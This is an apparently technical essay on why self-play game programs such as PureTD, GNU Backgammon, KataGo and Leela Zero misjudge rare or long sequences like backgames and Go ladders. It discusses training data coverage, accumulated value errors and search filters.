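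The study also examines individual positions, whereas a backgame is a class of positions. Most positions in the data occurred only once, and the error analysis excludes many of them. An ordinary middlegame position in backgammon may be just as unlikely to recur as a backgame position, but the data contain many more positions similar to it.

Neumann and Gros also cite an experiment in which Ruoss and colleagues changed the frequencies directly. They trained chess networks on annotated human games, sampling positions either uniformly or by how often they occurred. The networks trained with uniform sampling did better on chess puzzles. These networks did not learn by self-play, but the experiment shows that how often positions appear in training can affect what a network learns, even when the positions come from the same source.

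A program can also play perfectly from the standard start and still make mistakes elsewhere. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tests an AlphaZero variant on Chomp, a game in which players take turns biting pieces off a rectangular bar and the one left with the poisoned corner loses. On a 10×11 board, the program matched perfect play on all 793 moves of 60 games from the standard start, but scored only 0.829 out of 1 on a sample of other positions. The sampled positions were not always harder, since on a 9×10 board the program scored perfectly on the sample but made mistakes in 26 of 60 full games.

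### Why an avoided plan stays untested

In self-play, the network's own values affect which positions it is trained on. If it overvalues a plan, self-play produces games in which the plan does badly, and training on those games lowers the value. Self-play doesn't produce similar corrective data for a plan the network undervalues, because another plan is played instead. It therefore tends to correct overvaluation faster than undervaluation.

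A backgame usually needs contributions from both sides, since one player leaves blots and the other hits them. In self-play the same network controls both players, and it would readily hit blots but avoids leaving them. This keeps backgames rare even though a network that undervalues a backgame also overvalues the opponent's side of it, which might lead the opponent to steer the game there. Adams left blots everywhere and the bots sent the checkers back, but two equally strong copies of a network would seldom produce a game like that.

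Positions that arise only from strange or careless play can be missing from self-play even when they are easy to play. On GNU Backgammon's mailing list, Michel (2020), in *Re: Bug in rollout ?*, discussed a race with seven checkers stacked on one point and no further hitting possible. Øystein Schønning-Johansen called the position simple, but the program played many rolls badly on the first turn. Michel pointed out that such a stack would never occur in real play and was unlikely in training, as were the positions that followed it. Schønning-Johansen had guessed that the player on roll would lose a gammon about 15% of the time, while Michel's calculation gave about 1%. A rollout with two plies of look-ahead did much better than the network alone, but was still far from perfect. Rarity can explain the error, but a long horizon cannot, because the race was nearly over.

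In *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show mathematically how avoidance can sustain itself. In their simplest example, an agent chooses between two actions, S and E. It then receives two out of three numbers and has to reproduce them from a two-dimensional code. Two of the three numbers must share part of the code, and they interfere with each other if they occur together.

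After S, numbers 1 and 2 never occur together, so the best code for S lets them share. After E, they occur together half the time. E carries a bonus of 0.5 points, but the interference costs an average of 1 point, so the agent earns

- 0 from S, with the code fitted to S
- 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 from E, with the code fitted to S
- 0.5 from E, with the code fitted to E

The agent keeps choosing S, which produces data for which the S code is best. It would earn more if it switched to E and then refitted the code, but E looks worse under the old code.

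The low return from E is accurate for the agent as it currently plays. Something similar may happen with a backgammon program that plays backgames badly. It would get poor results from them, so avoiding them would be sensible until it learned to play them better. A value network can also misjudge the results that its own play would get.

Shi and colleagues also derive a general bound. Suppose that an action is better by Δ when the network is trained specifically for it, and that the action makes up a share w of the training data. For the better action to look no better than an alternative, the average loss must exceed its ideal value, in which every action is handled as well as it could be separately, by at least

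w · Δ

If w is two in a million and Δ is 0.2 points, the bound is 0.0000004. A network could therefore fit its data almost perfectly and still rank the two actions wrongly. The loss in this model is the reward the agent loses through its errors, so the bound does not apply directly to a backgammon network's squared errors, but those are also weighted by how often each position occurs.

The trap occurs only if the network has too little capacity. If a single set of weights can fit every action as well as separate training would, the best fit ranks the actions correctly as long as each has some share of the data. Shi and colleagues also trained neural networks with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning method, and found that agents initially biased toward different actions ended up ranking the actions in opposite orders on average. It is unknown whether PureTD's 563,000 weights are too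 few in this sense. A low visit rate also doesn't prove that a plan is undervalued, because a strong player avoids bad plans too. Murphy defended the programs' avoidance of backgames on these grounds.

### Endings that the training data leaves out

Self-play sometimes reaches a class of positions, but the training procedure leaves them out. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, describes an AlphaZero-style chess program in which very long endings were filling the training data with noisy positions. An earlier version of the program therefore excluded the late part of such games from its main training targets. It also searched those positions less deeply to save computation.

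The program then often failed to finish winning endgames before the limit on game length. When a game was cut off, the program used the value from a shallow search just before the cutoff as the result for training. In the worst period, about one position in seven was ineligible for training. Between 27% and 32% of games reached the limit, and 36–38% of the positions in the training data had a target that came from a cutoff. As the network learned less about finishing games, it left more of them unfinished, which made its training data less reliable.

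Braun restored the late positions with full search and added a full search at each cutoff. The program learned to convert its advantages again, but Braun changed the discounting of distant results, the length limit and the resignation rules at about the same time. The recovery therefore does not show how much of the problem came from the missing positions and how much from the poor cutoff values. A rule intended to make training more efficient had excluded these endings from it, though they were not rare in play.

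Resignation can hide positions in a similar way. When a program resigns, the game counts as a loss and nobody sees whether a comeback was possible. Braun's final version plays 20% of its games without resignation to check how often resigning would have been a mistake. It sets the resignation threshold so that the estimated upper limit for mistaken resignations is at most 2.5%. This controls the average error rate but may miss a rare class of positions where resigning is a mistake. If one resignation in 10,000 comes from such a class, and all of these are wrong, they add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall error rate.

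In backgammon, conceding when the opponent doubles has the same effect. In Ortega's backgame, accepting the double lost about 0.8 points on average, compared with a full point for conceding. A network that rated the position just 0.2 points too low would concede, and the game would end before any late hit. PureTD avoids this early in training because it plays about 49 million games without the doubling cube. But in the roughly 200 million games that follow, it uses its own estimates to decide which doubled positions to play out.

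### An unvisited branch in a common opening

A blind spot can also lie close to well-known positions. One example in Go is Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a complicated corner opening sequence. In the mailing-list thread *CGOS source on github* (Yamashita, 2021), David Wu, the developer of the Go program KataGo, estimated that up to 30% of the games between certain pairs of programs entered it. But it was rare in KataGo's self-play at the time, so KataGo had never learned to evaluate it correctly. An opponent could force the sequence from one side and would probably gain a winning advantage at the start of the game.

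Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, by contrast played the flying dagger often and had learned some of its lines. But in a game from January 2021 it made a big mistake at move 34. Its policy output gave too little weight to the opponent's reply at move 35, and it missed a strong but ugly-looking follow-up at move 37. According to Wu, the then-current versions of Leela Zero consistently chose the line that led to this mistake and consistently made it.

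Self-play can easily leave such a mistake uncorrected. When Leela Zero plays itself, the opponent gives moves 35 and 37 the same low rating and is unlikely to play them. Thousands of games may reach the position before move 34 without the opponent ever refuting that move. The punishment came only three moves later, so this error does not require a long horizon either.

Wu counted at least five or six enormous blind spots in different variations of the flying dagger opening, and said that even programs with some experience of it could go wrong. This is partly because the opening combines ladders with races to capture, which networks find hard for reasons besides inexperience. Later KataGo networks were much less vulnerable.

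### Whether dice or random moves solve the problem

Backgammon seems to need little extra exploration. Strehl found that adding explicit exploration to PureTD's training helped little, and credited the dice and the many stages of training with providing enough variety.

Dice vary the situations in which a player has to choose, but the network still chooses the play it rates highest from the roughly 20 that are legal for a typical roll. The rate of two runaway backgames per million games already includes the variety from the dice. An improvement confined to rare backgames would also barely change Strehl's measures of strength.

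Games without dice need more deliberate variation. As *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) notes, standard AlphaZero starts every self-play game from the empty board, so it can reach a distant branch only if all its earlier moves lead there. Some programs relax this rule, such as KataGo, which can start games from altered positions.

Boige and colleagues added variation by making the program play random moves. After testing different rates, they settled on 30% random moves for Connect Four and a small version of Hex, and they used 15% for Othello and 9×9 Go. That is a great deal of noise, but independent random moves are a poor way to discover a plan that takes several steps. Suppose that a plan needs five particular moves, that the network would reject each of them, and that there are 20 legal moves each time. With 30% random moves, the chance of playing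 all five is

(0.3 / 20)⁵ ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or less than one in a billion. Many different sequences lead to some kind of backgame, and the dice may force some of the moves, so the real chance would be much higher. But it still falls quickly as the number of unpopular moves increases.

Wu noticed a related problem with the flying dagger. Go programs can choose their opening moves with some randomness, but in such a sharp sequence they often weight certain moves so heavily that a reasonable amount of randomness doesn't lead them to try others. Sometimes adding randomness only slightly changed how often the sequence occurred, or just delayed the mistake.

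Even regular visits may not be enough if the network lacks capacity. In the example from Shi and colleagues, the best code stays bad for E until the agent chooses E more than about 38% of the time. Below that, E still looks worse and the agent drifts back to S. Fitting three numbers into two dimensions is an extreme shortage of capacity, so the 38% can't be used to estimate the threshold for a real backgammon network. But the example shows that occasional visits can leave an avoided action looking worse than it could be, even when the network fits its data as well as possible and the agent knows the exact return from each action.

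## Why the training targets repeat the error

Reaching a backgame more often helps only if the network then has a better value to learn from. Most of its training values come from the network itself, either directly or through the games it plays.

### Poor estimates and poor play

For a position x, let V(x) be the network's value, v_own(x) the average result when the program plays both sides from there, and v_best(x) the average result under perfect play. The network's error is the sum of two gaps:

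V(x) − v_best(x) = [V(x) − v_own(x)] + [v_own(x) − v_best(x)]

The first gap is the network's error in estimating v_own, the result of the program's own play. The second gap exists because the program plays badly. A rollout measures v_own, so training on rollouts can close the first gap but not the second.

Closing the first gap often improves play, because the program chooses its moves by comparing values. Self-play makes progress this way, but that depends on the rollouts ranking the moves correctly, and v_own includes every mistake the program makes later. A move that starts a good prime gains little in a rollout if the program then breaks the prime unnecessarily. The network learns a low value for the move, the program avoids it, and the next rollouts contain the same mistakes.

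We can also work out how large the second gap is. Under perfect play, the expected result stays the same on average from one turn to the next, and each mistake shifts it toward the other side by the cost of that mistake. So

v_own(x) − v_best(x) = E[points the opponent gives away − points the player gives away]

where E is the average over the games in the rollout. If each side gives away 0.01 points a turn, the mistakes balance and the rollout is right. If the trapped side gives away 0.02 a turn and the other side 0.01, then after thirty turns each the rollout is wrong by 0.3 points. This would explain the 2012 rollouts in which eXtreme Gammon 2 struggled to bring a prime home.

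In *misevaluation on 0-ply* (Heled, 2008), a user named Sven-Olav Norén worried about a similar effect in rollouts, which Norén often ran without look-ahead. At that setting, GNU Backgammon had chosen a play that lost a gammon about 80% of the time, by Norén's estimate, when a normal play would have lost one about 40% of the time. Heled replied that such errors usually have little effect on a rollout because it averages over many dice sequences. That is reasonable if both sides make mistakes about equally, but not if one side has the harder task.

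### How small inconsistencies add up

The first gap can be large even when the network's values look consistent from turn to turn. Let x′ be the next position when the program plays itself, with all values counted for the same player. The one-step inconsistency is

δ(x) = V(x) − E[V(x′)]

The true average result of the program's play has no such inconsistency, so v_own(x) = E[v_own(x′)]. Write e(x) for the first gap, V(x) − v_own(x). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

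e(x) = δ(x) + E[e(x′)]

The same equation holds for x′, for the position after it, and so on to the end of the game. There the program uses the actual result, so the error is zero. With T turns left, this leaves

e(x₀) = E[δ(x₀) + δ(x₁) + … + δ(x_{T−1})]

The network's error therefore equals the expected sum of the inconsistencies over the rest of the game. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) derives this for a sequence of moves without chance, and points out that it holds for any network at any stage of training. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves a version with chance and with discounting, which makes distant rewards count for less. Backgammon and Go programs normally have no reason to discount, since a late win is worth as much as an early one.

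Suppose 60 turns remain and the network's inconsistency is +0.01 at each. Its value estimate is 0.60 points too high now, 0.59 too high after one turn, 0.58 after two, and so on. Comparing neighbouring positions shows a difference of only 0.01, so each position contributes 0.0001 to the training loss, which squares the difference.

Random variation in the dice can also hide a difference of 0.01. In its earlier phase, PureTD computes each target from a single random roll. If a roll typically changes the equity by 0.2 points, the average over 400 positions has a standard error of 0.2 / √400 = 0.01, as large as the inconsistency.

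The errors add up like this only if they have the same sign. If each is equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the typical total is √60 × 0.01, or about 0.08 points. Xu and colleagues get the same square-root growth when they treat the inconsistencies as random noise. Making the game four times as long then doubles the total error, instead of quadrupling it as errors of the same sign would.

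Whether a network's errors cancel out probably depends on how much the turns resemble one another. An ordinary game can pass through an exchange of hits, a holding position and a race within a few turns, and a network may overrate one and underrate another. A player rolling a prime home faces much the same problem for dozens of turns, so a network that slightly overrates the prime is likely to do so on every turn.

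This is why horizon matters separately from rarity. Rare positions seldom come up in training, so their inconsistencies are seldom corrected. But even when positions come up often, the inconsistency at each step of a long sequence may be too small to attract much correction. An error is easier to detect in a short sequence, because an error of 0.6 over three turns requires an average inconsistency of 0.2. Norén's position was close to the end of the game, and a single ply of look-ahead was enough for GNU Backgammon to correct its choice.

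### Errors that cancel in the check

The inconsistencies may be spread unevenly. Fujimoto and colleagues explain that the one-step check subtracts one value from another, so errors of the same sign cancel. If a network overrates every position in a long containment game by 0.6 points, its values for those positions are consistent with one another. The full 0.6-point error appears only when the game leaves that class of positions, for example when the prime breaks.

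Training does receive a large correction at that point, but with one-step targets the correction moves back only one turn per round. Moving it back 60 turns therefore takes at least 60 rounds that contain such a game. PureTD's rounds have 1,000 games each, so at the earlier estimate of one extreme backgame every 500 rounds, this would take 30,000 rounds, or 30 million games. The real number could be smaller or larger because all positions share the same weights. Correcting the last position may immediately change the values of earlier ones too, though not always in the right direction.

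Fujimoto and colleagues tested how well inconsistency predicts accuracy on standard benchmark tasks. They trained networks to estimate the results of a fixed policy from a million recorded steps. Directly minimising the inconsistency made it smallest, but gave less accurate values than Fitted Q-Evaluation, which holds the targets fixed while the network fits them. The same was true even when the recorded steps came from the policy being evaluated. PureTD also holds its targets fixed during each round of training, so the result partly favours it. A network can learn good values from its own estimates, but a small inconsistency does not prove that those values are accurate.

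Fujimoto and colleagues show that with a discount factor of 0.99, an average inconsistency of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

The check also fails when a position's successors are missing from the data. In the paper's simplest example, one position leads to another and every reward is zero, so the correct value of both is zero. If the data contain only the step from the first position to the second, a network can give both a high value and still satisfy the check, because no example continues from the second position.

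Something similar can happen in self-play. PureTD's later targets average the network's values after all 21 possible rolls, but the game continues with only one roll and one play of it. If a network matched its targets in every legal position, its values would be right one turn before the end, therefore also two turns before the end, and so on back to the start. In practice, training fits only the positions that the games reach, so the moves that the program rejects can keep their wrong values.

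### What the training average guarantees

Theorists describe the difference between the positions in training and those where a player needs accurate values with a number called the concentrability coefficient. *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) defines it as

C = max over f of (mean squared inconsistency of f under the new policy) ÷ (mean squared inconsistency of f in the training data)

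where f is any value function the network could represent. A large C means that a good result in training says little about the positions the new policy will reach.

Suppose a class makes up two positions in a million in training, but an opponent steers every game into it. In the worst case, all of the network's inconsistency is in that class, so C can be as high as 500,000. If the mean squared inconsistency in training is 0.0001, the limit for the class is 0.0001 × 500,000 = 50. Its square root is about 7 points, but a player can lose at most 3 points at the current stake, so the training average puts no useful limit on the inconsistency in this class.

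Guarantees about the quality of play need a similar condition. The bounds in *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (2014) include coefficients for every position that some sequence of policies could reach, and a coefficient is infinite if training gives such a position no weight. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) notes a proof by Chen and Jiang that some limit on the mismatch between training positions and reachable positions is necessary. These are worst-case results, and networks usually do much better because they generalize from similar positions, though probably less in backgames.

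### Recent work on long horizons

Errors accumulate in the same way in offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns from recorded behaviour instead of playing new games. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compares a standard method that uses one-step targets with a version that follows the recorded steps further before using the network's value. The one-step version's values had larger errors, and it struggled on long tasks whatever its settings. The recorded data covered the task evenly, so a shortage of examples from particular situations is unlikely to explain these results.

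*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) uses an artificial task with known distances, so its error measurements do not depend on another program's estimates. It measures the average error for pairs of points at least half the task's length apart. Following more of the recorded steps substantially reduced the error for one method. Learning short distances before the longer ones built from them also helped, especially in longer tasks. In a backgame, the equivalent would be to learn the final bearoff first, then containment, then the wait for a hit.

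Longer targets have a cost, however, which Xu and colleagues express in an approximate formula:

error² ≈ (H / n) · L + (1 − 1/n)² · H² · A²

Here H is the horizon, n is the number of recorded steps a target follows, L is the mean squared difference between the network's values and the targets, and A is the average amount each recorded action loses compared with the policy the network is supposed to evaluate. The first term is the accumulated inconsistency, treated as random. The second comes from the mistakes in the recorded play, which don't average out.

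With H = 60, n = 1 and L = 0.0001, the error is about 0.08. A full rollout (n = 60) reduces the first term to L. But if the player loses an average of 0.005 points per decision, a Performance Rating of 2.5 and exceptionally good for a human, the second term alone gives an error of about 0.3. The formula describes a single decision-maker, so the error would be smaller if the opponent's mistakes offset some of the player's.

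One method chooses the length of each target step by step. It follows a recorded action only if the network values it at least as highly as the best of several alternatives, and otherwise uses the network's value at that point. On long benchmark tasks, this did better than one-step or fixed-length targets, and most of its targets were short. But the method relies on the network's own estimates of the actions. If the network underrates the right way to bring a prime home, the method will stop following the examples that could correct that error.

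*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (Abraham, Shi and Finn, 2026) penalises the network when its values violate inequalities derived from several consecutive steps. These inequalities are based on the idea that the best achievable result should be at least as good as the result of following a known sequence of actions and then playing well. This method also beat both kinds of fixed target. It is harder to use in a two-player game, where a sequence may succeed only because the opponent played badly.

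### Containment positions in GNU Backgammon, 2003 to 2005

GNU Backgammon's developers ran into both gaps while trying to improve its play in containment positions. In *bug in 3 ply equities* (November 2003), Sconyers reported a position in which the opponent had one checker left to bear off, stuck behind a complete six-point prime. The player on roll still had all fifteen checkers on the board and had to bear off nearly all of them before that checker got home. A single game decided the match, and Sconyers put the player's chance of winning at 8%, without showing a calculation. The program's direct estimate was 9.69%, but with three plies of look-ahead it estimated about 31% for each of its leading plays.

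If 8% is correct, look-ahead made a good estimate much worse. It replaced the network's value for the current position with an average of its values three turns later, which were less accurate. The search worked as intended, but those later values were its only source of information about the position.

Johansen (2003), from the same thread, includes Heled's reply. Heled agreed that the program needed a better network for containment but had been unable to train one, "perhaps due to chicken-and-egg problem" and perhaps for other reasons. The network needed good values to play the games it had to learn them from, in which both sides handled containment well. Heled was also more concerned about overall playing strength and thought the program's checker play in these positions was reasonable.

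A few days later, *gnubg defends poorly against outer primes* (Alma, 2003) described a rollout problem caused by how GNU Backgammon played the position. One player had a checker trapped behind a prime outside the home board. GNU Backgammon's direct evaluation was that this player should clearly accept a double, but its rollout implied that the player should concede. Alma saved the games from the rollout, imported them into Snowie, and found that GNU Backgammon had played the trapped side very poorly.

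For instance, the program failed to bring the trapped checker up to the edge of the prime. A checker directly behind five blocked points can escape with a 6, but one further back cannot jump them with a single die. The program also accepted doubles far too late, even with a checker behind a complete six-point prime. The other player could therefore wait for a nearly certain win and still have the double accepted, so the rollout showed little benefit from doubling early.

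In this position, the network valued the trapped side too highly for how the program actually played it, but the program played that side so badly that its results were far below what good play would achieve. These two gaps largely offset each other, so the direct evaluation led to the right decision, which in Alma's view was a clear acceptance. Training the network on the rollout result would have closed the first gap and made the decision wrong.

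In the thread that Sconyers started, Heled (2003) found it hard to believe that the program was so weak here. Heled reported a 0-ply rollout of 1,296 games, of which the side with the prime apparently won 75.58%. Heled also analysed at 2-ply ten continuations that the program had played at 0-ply, and wrote, "All seems normal".

Alma (2003) answered that the program did play the trapped side badly, and that this was why a stronger rollout, played at the "world class" level for 108 games, also led to the wrong doubling decision. Heled's check could easily have missed the problem. Ten games are a small sample, and the 2-ply analysis uses the same network two turns later, so it finds a mistake only if the network's values reveal it by then. The benefit of moving a checker to the edge of a prime may come many turns later. If the network underrates that checker both at 0-ply and two turns later,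 both settings produce the same bad move.

Alma's conclusion depended on Snowie, which could be wrong. When Alma suggested using Snowie's rollouts to train GNU Backgammon, Johansen (2003) answered that GNU Backgammon might then learn Snowie's mistakes. Snowie also could not run rollouts automatically, so someone would have to enter an enormous number of positions by hand, and few of the developers owned a copy.

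Alma replied (2003) that Snowie or human experts would only have to bring the network up to a minimal level, after which it could learn from its own rollouts. Johansen could not say how many positions this would require but expected thousands. Both assumed that the network could represent these positions well, but they recognised that it might lack the capacity to do so, whatever the training data. That would be a separate cause of error from biased targets.

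The difficulty remained in June 2005, when Heled told Adams that the program could not learn such positions from its own rollouts or from human games, because even a reasonable starting network would need tens of thousands of examples. Heled suggested finding a strategy that was simple enough to program by hand and played these positions better than GNU Backgammon, so that the program could learn from that strategy's games. Heled had tried to write one and found it "not so easy".

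The developers never separated the chicken-and-egg problem from the other possible causes, which included few examples, a small network and limited computing power. Michel later made progress with a few hundred hand-picked prime positions (Michel 2019, *current development*), which suggests that at least some of these errors were not permanent.

### Collecting positions on which two depths disagree

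The developers could not roll out every position, so they needed an automatic way to find the ones the network misjudged. When Heled asked for examples of badly played containment positions, Shaw (2002) proposed two tests in *please have a look at*. One was to look for a large difference between evaluations at odd and even plies, which is a sign of inconsistency. The other was to look for a large difference between the evaluation and a rollout, which measures the first gap directly but takes much longer. Neither test measures the second gap.

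Heled (2003) described building an early training set for GNU Backgammon by first adding positions that the program visibly misplayed, then random positions from self-play, and rolling each out 576 times at 0-ply. This corrected Johansen's account in *GNU Backgammon overview/background* (2003), which said that the program played itself and stored any position where its equity at 0-ply and 1-ply differed by more than a threshold, which Johansen remembered as 0.1 points. Heled replied that such a filter "would have been a good way to do it", but that the actual method was simpler.

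A later method did use a filter, but it compared moves instead of equities. Heled (2020), in *The status of gnubg?*, reproduces Schønning-Johansen's instructions for it:

1. The program plays many games against itself. At each turn, it finds its preferred move at 0-ply and at 2-ply.
2. If the two moves differ, it stores the position after each of them.
3. It rolls out the stored positions to get better values.
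4. It trains the network on these values, and the process can start again with the new network.

The filter focuses training on positions where a better evaluation would change the program's play. Heled (2012) explained that positions were stored in pairs to improve move decisions, which depend more on the difference between two values than on their exact level.

The third step was different for GNU Backgammon's older networks, though, from what Johansen describes. *Is it time for Gnubg 0.15?* (Shaw, 2006) quotes a message in which Heled said that the training values were 2-ply evaluations, not rollout results. Heled (2013) confirmed this, describing "many iterations" of evaluation and training. With 2-ply targets, each iteration carries information back two turns. A 60-turn sequence then has 30 links instead of 60, but an inconsistency of 0.02 at each link still adds up to 0.6.

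A move-disagreement filter misses a position when both depths choose the same wrong move, as probably happened in the games Heled checked. It also misses a position when the values are badly wrong but the ranking is not. It would have skipped the backgame that Eberlein reported, for example, because the same play came first at every depth despite equity swings of about 0.8 points. Johansen described an equity filter with a threshold of only 0.1, which would have flagged that position, but Heled said this filter had never existed.

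The games that supply the positions also limit the training, because a filter cannot select a position that never occurs in them. Heled, writing as pepster, said in *Training neural nets* (2002) that neither self-play nor games between bots and people contained enough "unfamiliar" territory. A player could easily lead the networks into positions they handled badly by leaving blots in the right places.

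Even the developers' test of a new network could favour the old mistakes. Volunteers collected roughly half a million positions, by Johansen's recollection, from online games and rolled them out with GNU Backgammon. The developers kept these positions out of training and judged networks by how closely they agreed with the rollouts. This is a fair test of the first gap, but where the program misplays a position, the rollout includes that misplay, and a network that evaluates the position correctly can score worse.

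Michel later rolled out the training positions as well, once faster processors made this practical, and also added a version of each position with the other player to roll. According to Michel's message in Heled (2013), the second change greatly reduced the differences between odd and even plies. This made the network more consistent but may also have made Shaw's first test less useful for finding the remaining errors.

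### Good moves that the search discards

Look-ahead can correct the network's errors only on the moves it examines. To save time, GNU Backgammon ranks the legal plays at 0-ply and searches only some of them more deeply, a step its manual calls a move filter. For a 2-ply decision, the "Normal" filter keeps up to eight plays whose equity is within 0.16 points of the best. *Move filters* (Michel, 2024) lists the same limits for the program's "world class" level. A typical roll allows about 20 plays, so more than half may never reach the deeper search.

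Chow started a mailing-list discussion of this in 2019 with a position from a game against eXtreme Gammon. He thought the right play was to hit two of the opponent's checkers. Another member analysed the position with GNU Backgammon at 4-ply and found this double hit ranked 49th. The filter for that setting kept only 16 plays, so the program had never evaluated the double hit beyond 0-ply. When the member raised the limit to 50, the double hit came first with an equity of +0.164, ahead of the previous favourite at +0.138.

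Michel disputed that the program's other choices were bad. The program rated two of them at +0.174 and +0.155 at 2-ply, and Michel thought either could easily be better than the double hit. The double hit's 0.026-point lead at 4-ply came from the same network, with a search a few turns deeper. The example shows how a filter can hide the play that a program's own search would rate highest, but the double hit may not be the best play.

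Michel had explained a similar failure in a February 2018 message quoted in *Possible evaluation bug* (Heled, 2018). The reasonable plays all moved a checker from the 24-point to the 19-point, but only one of the eight plays that passed the filter did. A wider filter let through three more, and those four ranked highest at 2-ply. Some reasonable plays were still missing, and the program's equities for those it examined differed too much. Its estimates improved at 3-ply and looked right to Michel at 4-ply, where all the sensible plays were within 0.02 points of one another. In this position, the network's errors did shrink over a few turns, and deeper search with a wide enough filter could correct them.

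A narrow filter can also keep such positions out of the training data. If the 2-ply player evaluates only plays that pass a 0-ply filter, it cannot choose a good play that the filter removed. The two depths may then agree on one of the remaining plays, and a method that collects only disagreements will not store the position.

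## Ladders in Go: long forced sequences and shallow search

A Go ladder may take more than forty moves to resolve, and a search can discard the right line at many points along the way. Unlike backgames, ladder threats are common, so rarity alone cannot explain why strong networks misjudge them.

### A ladder move by move

The forum user xela, in *How LZ reads out ladders*, tested Leela Zero on a corner position where White can start a ladder. Players name an intersection by its column (A to T from the left, skipping I) and its row, counted from the bottom. In xela's position, a lone black stone at F4 has white stones on two sides and liberties at F5 and G4. Suppose for now that the upper right of the board is empty. The chase begins like this:

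1. White plays G4, leaving the stone with one liberty, at F5. Players call this kind of threat atari.
2. Black extends to F5. The two stones now have liberties at F6 and G5.
3. White plays F6, leaving only G5.
4. Black extends to G5 and has liberties at G6 and H5.
5. White plays H5, leaving only G6.
6. Black extends to G6 and has liberties at G7 and H6.

After move 6, the end of the chain looks just as it did after move 2, but one column further right and one row higher. The same four moves repeat up the diagonal until Black reaches the right edge and runs out of room. If Black keeps running, White captures 27 stones on move 53.

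With one extra black stone at Q16, twelve rows above G4, the first 41 moves stay the same. On move 42, Black reaches Q15 and connects to the extra stone, which gives the chain four liberties. White can no longer capture it and has 21 new stones in two thin diagonal lines, where Black can often threaten two stones at once. The stone at Q16 turns G4 from an excellent move into a serious mistake, although nothing in the lower left has changed.

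The exact location matters too. A black stone at N16, three columns to the left, would not have helped. The chase fills four neighbouring diagonals, two with black stones and two with white, and a stone on the next diagonal on either side can also interfere. In *Deep learning and ladder blindness*, a forum thread started by MikeKyle, John Fairbairn called this the rule of six and wrote that people apply it instead of reading out most ladders. Another strong player in the thread had never heard of it.

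### Common threats that players seldom carry out

Ladders are common in Go games, as The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* notes, but strong players rarely play a long one to the end, because the player who would lose by it can usually see this in advance and plays elsewhere. Bill Spight, another forum user, found xela's corner in two professional games, from 1941 and 2001. In both, White played G4, Black moved to C7 instead of running, and White captured the stone with F5, so the ladder was never played out.

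Positions with a ladder threat make up a much larger share of the training data than backgames do, and a network that misjudges them is often penalized for it. But positions in the middle and at the end of a long chase are rare. When one of Leela Zero's smaller networks followed xela's ladder almost to the edge, it still gave Black a 69% chance of winning just before White's decisive move, then gave White 100.0% after it.

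The training targets are also more direct than in backgammon. Programs modelled on AlphaZero train their value output on the final result of each game, so the outcome of a ladder does not have to propagate back one turn at a time. But the result still depends on how the program plays. If both sides treat a broken ladder (one that fails) as a working one, Black abandons the stone and White profits, so the result seems to confirm their misjudgment of the ladder.

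### A long calculation in a fixed number of layers

Without search, a network evaluates every position in a single pass through the same number of layers. Following a ladder move by move is a serial calculation, because each move depends on the one before. The ladder with the stone at Q16 takes 42 steps, and each step would probably need several layers to find the last liberty, add a stone and count the liberties again. Training on more data doesn't add layers, so following a long enough ladder this way will still take more layers than the network has.

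Distance is another limit. Leela Zero's network is convolutional, so each layer updates an intersection using only that intersection and its eight neighbours. The layers come in blocks of two, so information moves at most two intersections per block, as *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* explains. A signal from Q16 needs about six blocks to reach G4. A network with fewer blocks can combine information from the two areas only in its last few layers, which process the whole board at once.

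However, a network can judge a ladder without playing it out. In MikeKyle's thread, a user called moha described a shortcut that finds the nearest stone along each relevant diagonal and checks whose comes first. A network can scan all the diagonals at once, so this takes far fewer steps than the ladder has moves. Several layers still have to pass the information along, and moha thought the method was close to the most complicated one that ordinary training could find.

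Leela Zero's largest network, with 40 blocks, seems to have learned something similar. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* tested it on 50 pairs of boards, with one board in each pair containing a ladder breaker (a stone that rescues the defender) and the other not. The network's policy gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it.

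The study then ran the network on the board without a breaker, but replaced some of its internal numbers with those from the board with one. The network has 256 channels, each holding one number per intersection. Replacing one channel in the first five blocks produced about 80% of the full change, measured on a logarithmic scale. The network's verdict on the ladder appeared in that channel almost as soon as information from the breaker could have arrived, so the network can hardly have followed the ladder move by move. The network also had separate mechanisms for ladders in each of the four diagonal directions, although the rules are the same in all of them.

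### Why the search may stop too soon

Search can supply the missing steps, because each visit runs the network again one move further along. Reaching the end of a 42-move ladder takes at least 42 visits along the same line, unless the network evaluates the outcome correctly earlier. The policy therefore has to keep proposing the forced moves. In explaining the ladder mistakes of its program ELF OpenGo, Facebook AI (2019) noted that the chance of picking every correct move in a long sequence is low even if each one is likely. If a search picked moves at random, with a 95% chance of being right each time, it would get through 41 moves about 12% of the time.

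A real tree search does better, since it returns to lines that look good. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives the rule that KataGo uses. At each position, the search follows the move c with the highest score

V(c) + 1.1 · P(c) · √N / (1 + N(c))

where V(c) is the average value found after the move, P(c) is the probability from the policy output, N(c) is the number of visits the move has had, and N is the total for all moves from that position. For a move without visits, the program assumes a value up to 0.2 below that of the position itself.

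Suppose that running from the ladder has no visits and starts 0.2 behind the leading move. After many visits, the second term is small for the leading move, so we can ignore it. The search then tries running once 1.1 · P · √N exceeds 0.2, or

N > (0.2 / (1.1 · P))²

This takes about 330 visits if P is 1% and about 33,000 if P is 0.1%. These visits must all go to the position where the choice arises, so in a side variation that gets only 50 visits, the search would never try the 1% move, however many visits the program used in total.

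The search keeps no separate record of ladders it has already read, so it may have to work out the same ladder again in each of hundreds of variations. A person can read a ladder once and remember the result until someone plays a stone near its path.

### AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo

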